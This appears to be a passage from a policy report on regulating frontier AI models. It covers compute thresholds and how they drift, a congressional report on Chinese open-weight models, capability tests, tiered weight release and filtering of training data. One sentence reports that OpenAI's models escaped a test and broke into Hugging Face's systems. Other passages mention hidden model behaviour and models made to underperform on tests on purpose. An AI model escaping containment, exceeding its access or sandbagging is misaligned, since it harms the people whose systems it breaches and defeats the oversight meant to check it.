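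New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The request came after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

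California has since created a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and a register of auditors that starts in 2029, but neither requires developers to accept an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September Newsom also asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory outside checks and emergency shutdowns. Congress could change all of this. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

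### Why a fixed line drifts

A given amount of compute produces a better model each year because researchers find more efficient ways to train. If training efficiency improves k-fold a year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need

C ÷ k^t

after t years. Bengio and colleagues gave a value of 2.5 for k in 2024. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 4 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two and about 10²⁴ after five. A developer could then build a model with the same capability and stay far below California's mark.

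The rate may well be higher now, since AI systems do much of the engineering in AI research. The next table shows how soon developers could use less compute to match the capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, assuming three different rates. The first rate is the 2024 estimate, and the other two are assumptions.

| Compute needed in future | k = 2.5 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
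| 10²³ FLOP | 7.5 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 5 × 10²² FLOP (four GPUs for a year) | 8.3 years | 4.7 years | 3.3 years |

Bengio and colleagues estimated that chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective each year. Combined with better training methods, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $270,000 in five years, which a well-funded university group could afford.

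The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady rate and helps all capabilities equally, which is unlikely. Some abilities may need large models for a long time. Others may spread faster, because developers can cheaply give a small model some of a stronger model's abilities by training it on the stronger model's answers. The FLOP count also does not capture improvements that come from letting a finished model run for longer before it answers.

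A fixed line can also become too strict. Developers use more compute each year, so ordinary models eventually cross a line that once only the most capable models crossed. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and training compute keeps doubling about every five months, a frontier model will take about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years.

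So the right correction depends on the purpose of the line:

| Purpose of the line | Where it should be after two years |
| --- | --- |
| Cover the models at the frontier of the day | 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cover models as capable as today's 10²⁶-FLOP models | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The second line is about 175 times lower than the first. Both laws lean towards the first purpose. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to keep them aimed at models and developers "at the frontier". The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones. Following the frontier keeps the number of regulated developers small, but it would let developers escape most duties for a capability that seemed dangerous a few years earlier.

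The EU can change its threshold more easily than California can. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. *Recital 111* (European Commission) describes the threshold as "initial" and calls for capability tests alongside it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers were covered, but lawmakers removed that power, so a change now needs a new law. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

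### Rules based on where a model comes from

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is about a different line, between Chinese and other models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees behind the report, began the investigation in April 2026 and published the report on 20 November. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

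The chairmen warn of hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may miss, powerful tools for cyberattacks, and dependence on suppliers who may later raise prices or restrict access. They also say Chinese developers used false accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. They compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. Models would be harder to trace than equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

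The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a record of the models inside each product, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models for federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). In September a congressional committee had already advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

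A model's country of origin matters to a bank that has to trust its supplier, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a criminal could do with the model. An American open-weight model as capable as a Chinese one would be just as easy to misuse, and a federal ban wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the Chinese model. The committees' own evidence on cyberattacks therefore better supports judging models by capability than by origin.

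A broad ban could also harm safety research. Schreiber and Goldstein found the insecure-code effect consistently in only two open-weight models, both Chinese. The recommendation on federal contracts needn't apply to university grants, but Congress would have to make this clear, because universities depend on federal money and may avoid anything that seems to threaten it. The proposed American open-weight programme would help researchers most if it also published training data and copies of the models saved during training.

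### Tests, tiers and filtered data

**Capability tests** measure danger more directly than compute does. Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capabilities, so that duties tighten if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. A regulator might, for example, require extra safeguards once a model could help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack. Such a rule would still apply at the same level of capability as training became cheaper, and it would also cover specialised models.

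It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a better prompt or more training may bring the ability out later. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend large safety margins. Testers should also fine-tune open models before testing them, because users can do the same. This testing takes experts and time, so requiring it of every student who publishes a small model would create the kind of hurdle that Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid.

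Compute can still serve as a first filter. A law could exempt general models below a low compute threshold, unless the developer had trained them specifically for a dangerous field, and require capability tests for models above it. Regulators would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. They could also add a cheap general exam as a rough guide to dangerous knowledge, though a developer could deliberately make a model do badly on it.

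**Tiered release** replaces the choice between open and closed with several steps. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter release conditions for more capable models. A developer might first offer a model through an API, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only when tests and outside defences are good enough. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that access to some weights might stay limited to verified users and approved purposes.

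The middle step is the hardest to keep secure. If each of 100 research groups has a 1% chance a year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With ten groups it is about 10%. For a model that really is too dangerous to publish, white-box access through an API, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, would be safer. Tiered release also needs fair rules about who gets access, because otherwise companies could use it to exclude their critics.

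**Filtering the training data** is meant to make an open model safer before release. The developer removes documents on subjects such as dangerous biology, so that the model never learns the material and removing its safeguards cannot expose it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted further training on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, far longer than models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

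Filtering training data suits fields in which the dangerous knowledge is narrow. It suits cyberattacks less well, because a model that can find and repair software faults has much of what it needs to exploit them. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix models that are already public, and it depends on developers choosing to do it. For a public project like Apertus, which already documents its data, filtering would add fairly little work and could let the developers keep publishing the weights of more capable models.
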